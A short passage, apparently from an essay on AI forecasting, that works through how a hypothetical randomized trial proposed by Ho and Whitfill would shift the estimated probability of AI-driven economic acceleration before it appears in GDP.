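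Suppose an AI company runs the randomized trial that Ho and Whitfill proposed, and that it gives the right answer 80% of the time. An "easy" result would raise the probability of an acceleration to 49%, and a "hard" result would lower it to 16%. Either result would change the forecast by about 16 points, possibly years before anything showed up in GDP.
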